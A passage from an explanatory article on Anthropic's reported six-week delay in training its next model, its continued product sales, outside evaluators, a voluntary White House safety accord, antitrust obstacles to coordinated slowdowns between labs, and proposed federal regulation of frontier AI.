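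That possibility is hard to rule out. Labs spend time on later stages of training between pretraining runs, and Anthropic could easily claim afterwards that it had planned to start in November. The best evidence against the possibility is the prospectus, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that Anthropic moved something. A large transfer of staff would also be hard to invent, since hundreds of people would know if it hadn't happened. Neither point confirms how long the delay was.

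The other complaint is that Anthropic kept selling new models. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that the updates continued. Anthropic's best-documented sacrifice so far is delaying the training of a model that wouldn't have earned anything that quarter. The paused releases may have cost it more, but nobody can compare them with what rivals were selling without knowing their names or dates.

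Anthropic kept selling Fable 5.2 while it delayed training its next model, so its slowdown did not extend to the products it depended on for revenue. The delay could still have been real, because Fable 5.2 was already trained, and the security of the next model's weights had little to do with whether customers could safely use Fable 5.2.

Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow a lab down. In August, Anthropic revealed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to sell it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its own work days later, while Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were strong enough to carry on.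 By the end of November, Anthropic had paused too.

The announcement did not clearly hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on 30 November. But the index company MSCI added the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track them to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. It is still evidence against the idea that a listed company's share price will always collapse if the company waits six weeks.

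Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and promised them "employee-like access". One of them could settle the question of dates by looking at the training schedule as it stood in October and reporting when pretraining actually began. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but finds that labs aren't giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Reporting a start date would reveal very little about Anthropic's trade secrets.

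### Getting rivals to wait too

Amodei does not think Anthropic should stop alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. He proposes what he calls a race to the top, in which a company adopts a good practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Anthropic tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), those companies then usually take more interest in it. Amodei concedes that this approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

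Embedded evaluators are the best example so far of a safety measure spreading between labs. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and the White House then encouraged similar steps across the industry. But hosting an evaluator takes far less of a lab's time than a six-week delay, and no rival appears to have responded to Anthropic's delay with one of its own. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI publicly called for limits on superintelligence and asked every frontier lab to commit to staying in control of it. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's statement contained no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

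The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, may make comparisons between labs easier. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

Auditors could make a lab more likely to wait by confirming that its rivals are waiting too. At present, each lab has only the others' word. But hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to wait, and the companies choose and presumably pay their own auditors. How much the audits help will depend largely on whether they cover training schedules and testing time or only check that a company has the right procedures on paper.

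A direct agreement between the labs would be simpler, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to hold back better coding models for two months, their customers would have to keep paying for older ones. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown already amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

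The suit may fail, since public statements in favour of slowing down are very different from a secret deal, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to advise against discussing release dates with a rival. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei thinks governments may need to provide limited antitrust exemptions for safety work. In November, most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

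A law would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made a deal with each other. It would also stop a less careful lab from gaining by going first, at least within the United States. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. He would also let them pace development, either by limiting computing power for research or by stopping models that reach a threshold without matching safeguards. He prefers the second option because it rewards a lab for making its models safer.

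A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was much weaker. Tech Trenches, citing Politico's report of 16 October, says only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic may have changed its mind in those six weeks, or it may ask legislators for less than it proposes in public.

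Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority, which they did in November. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait does not yet have a bill or a sponsor.
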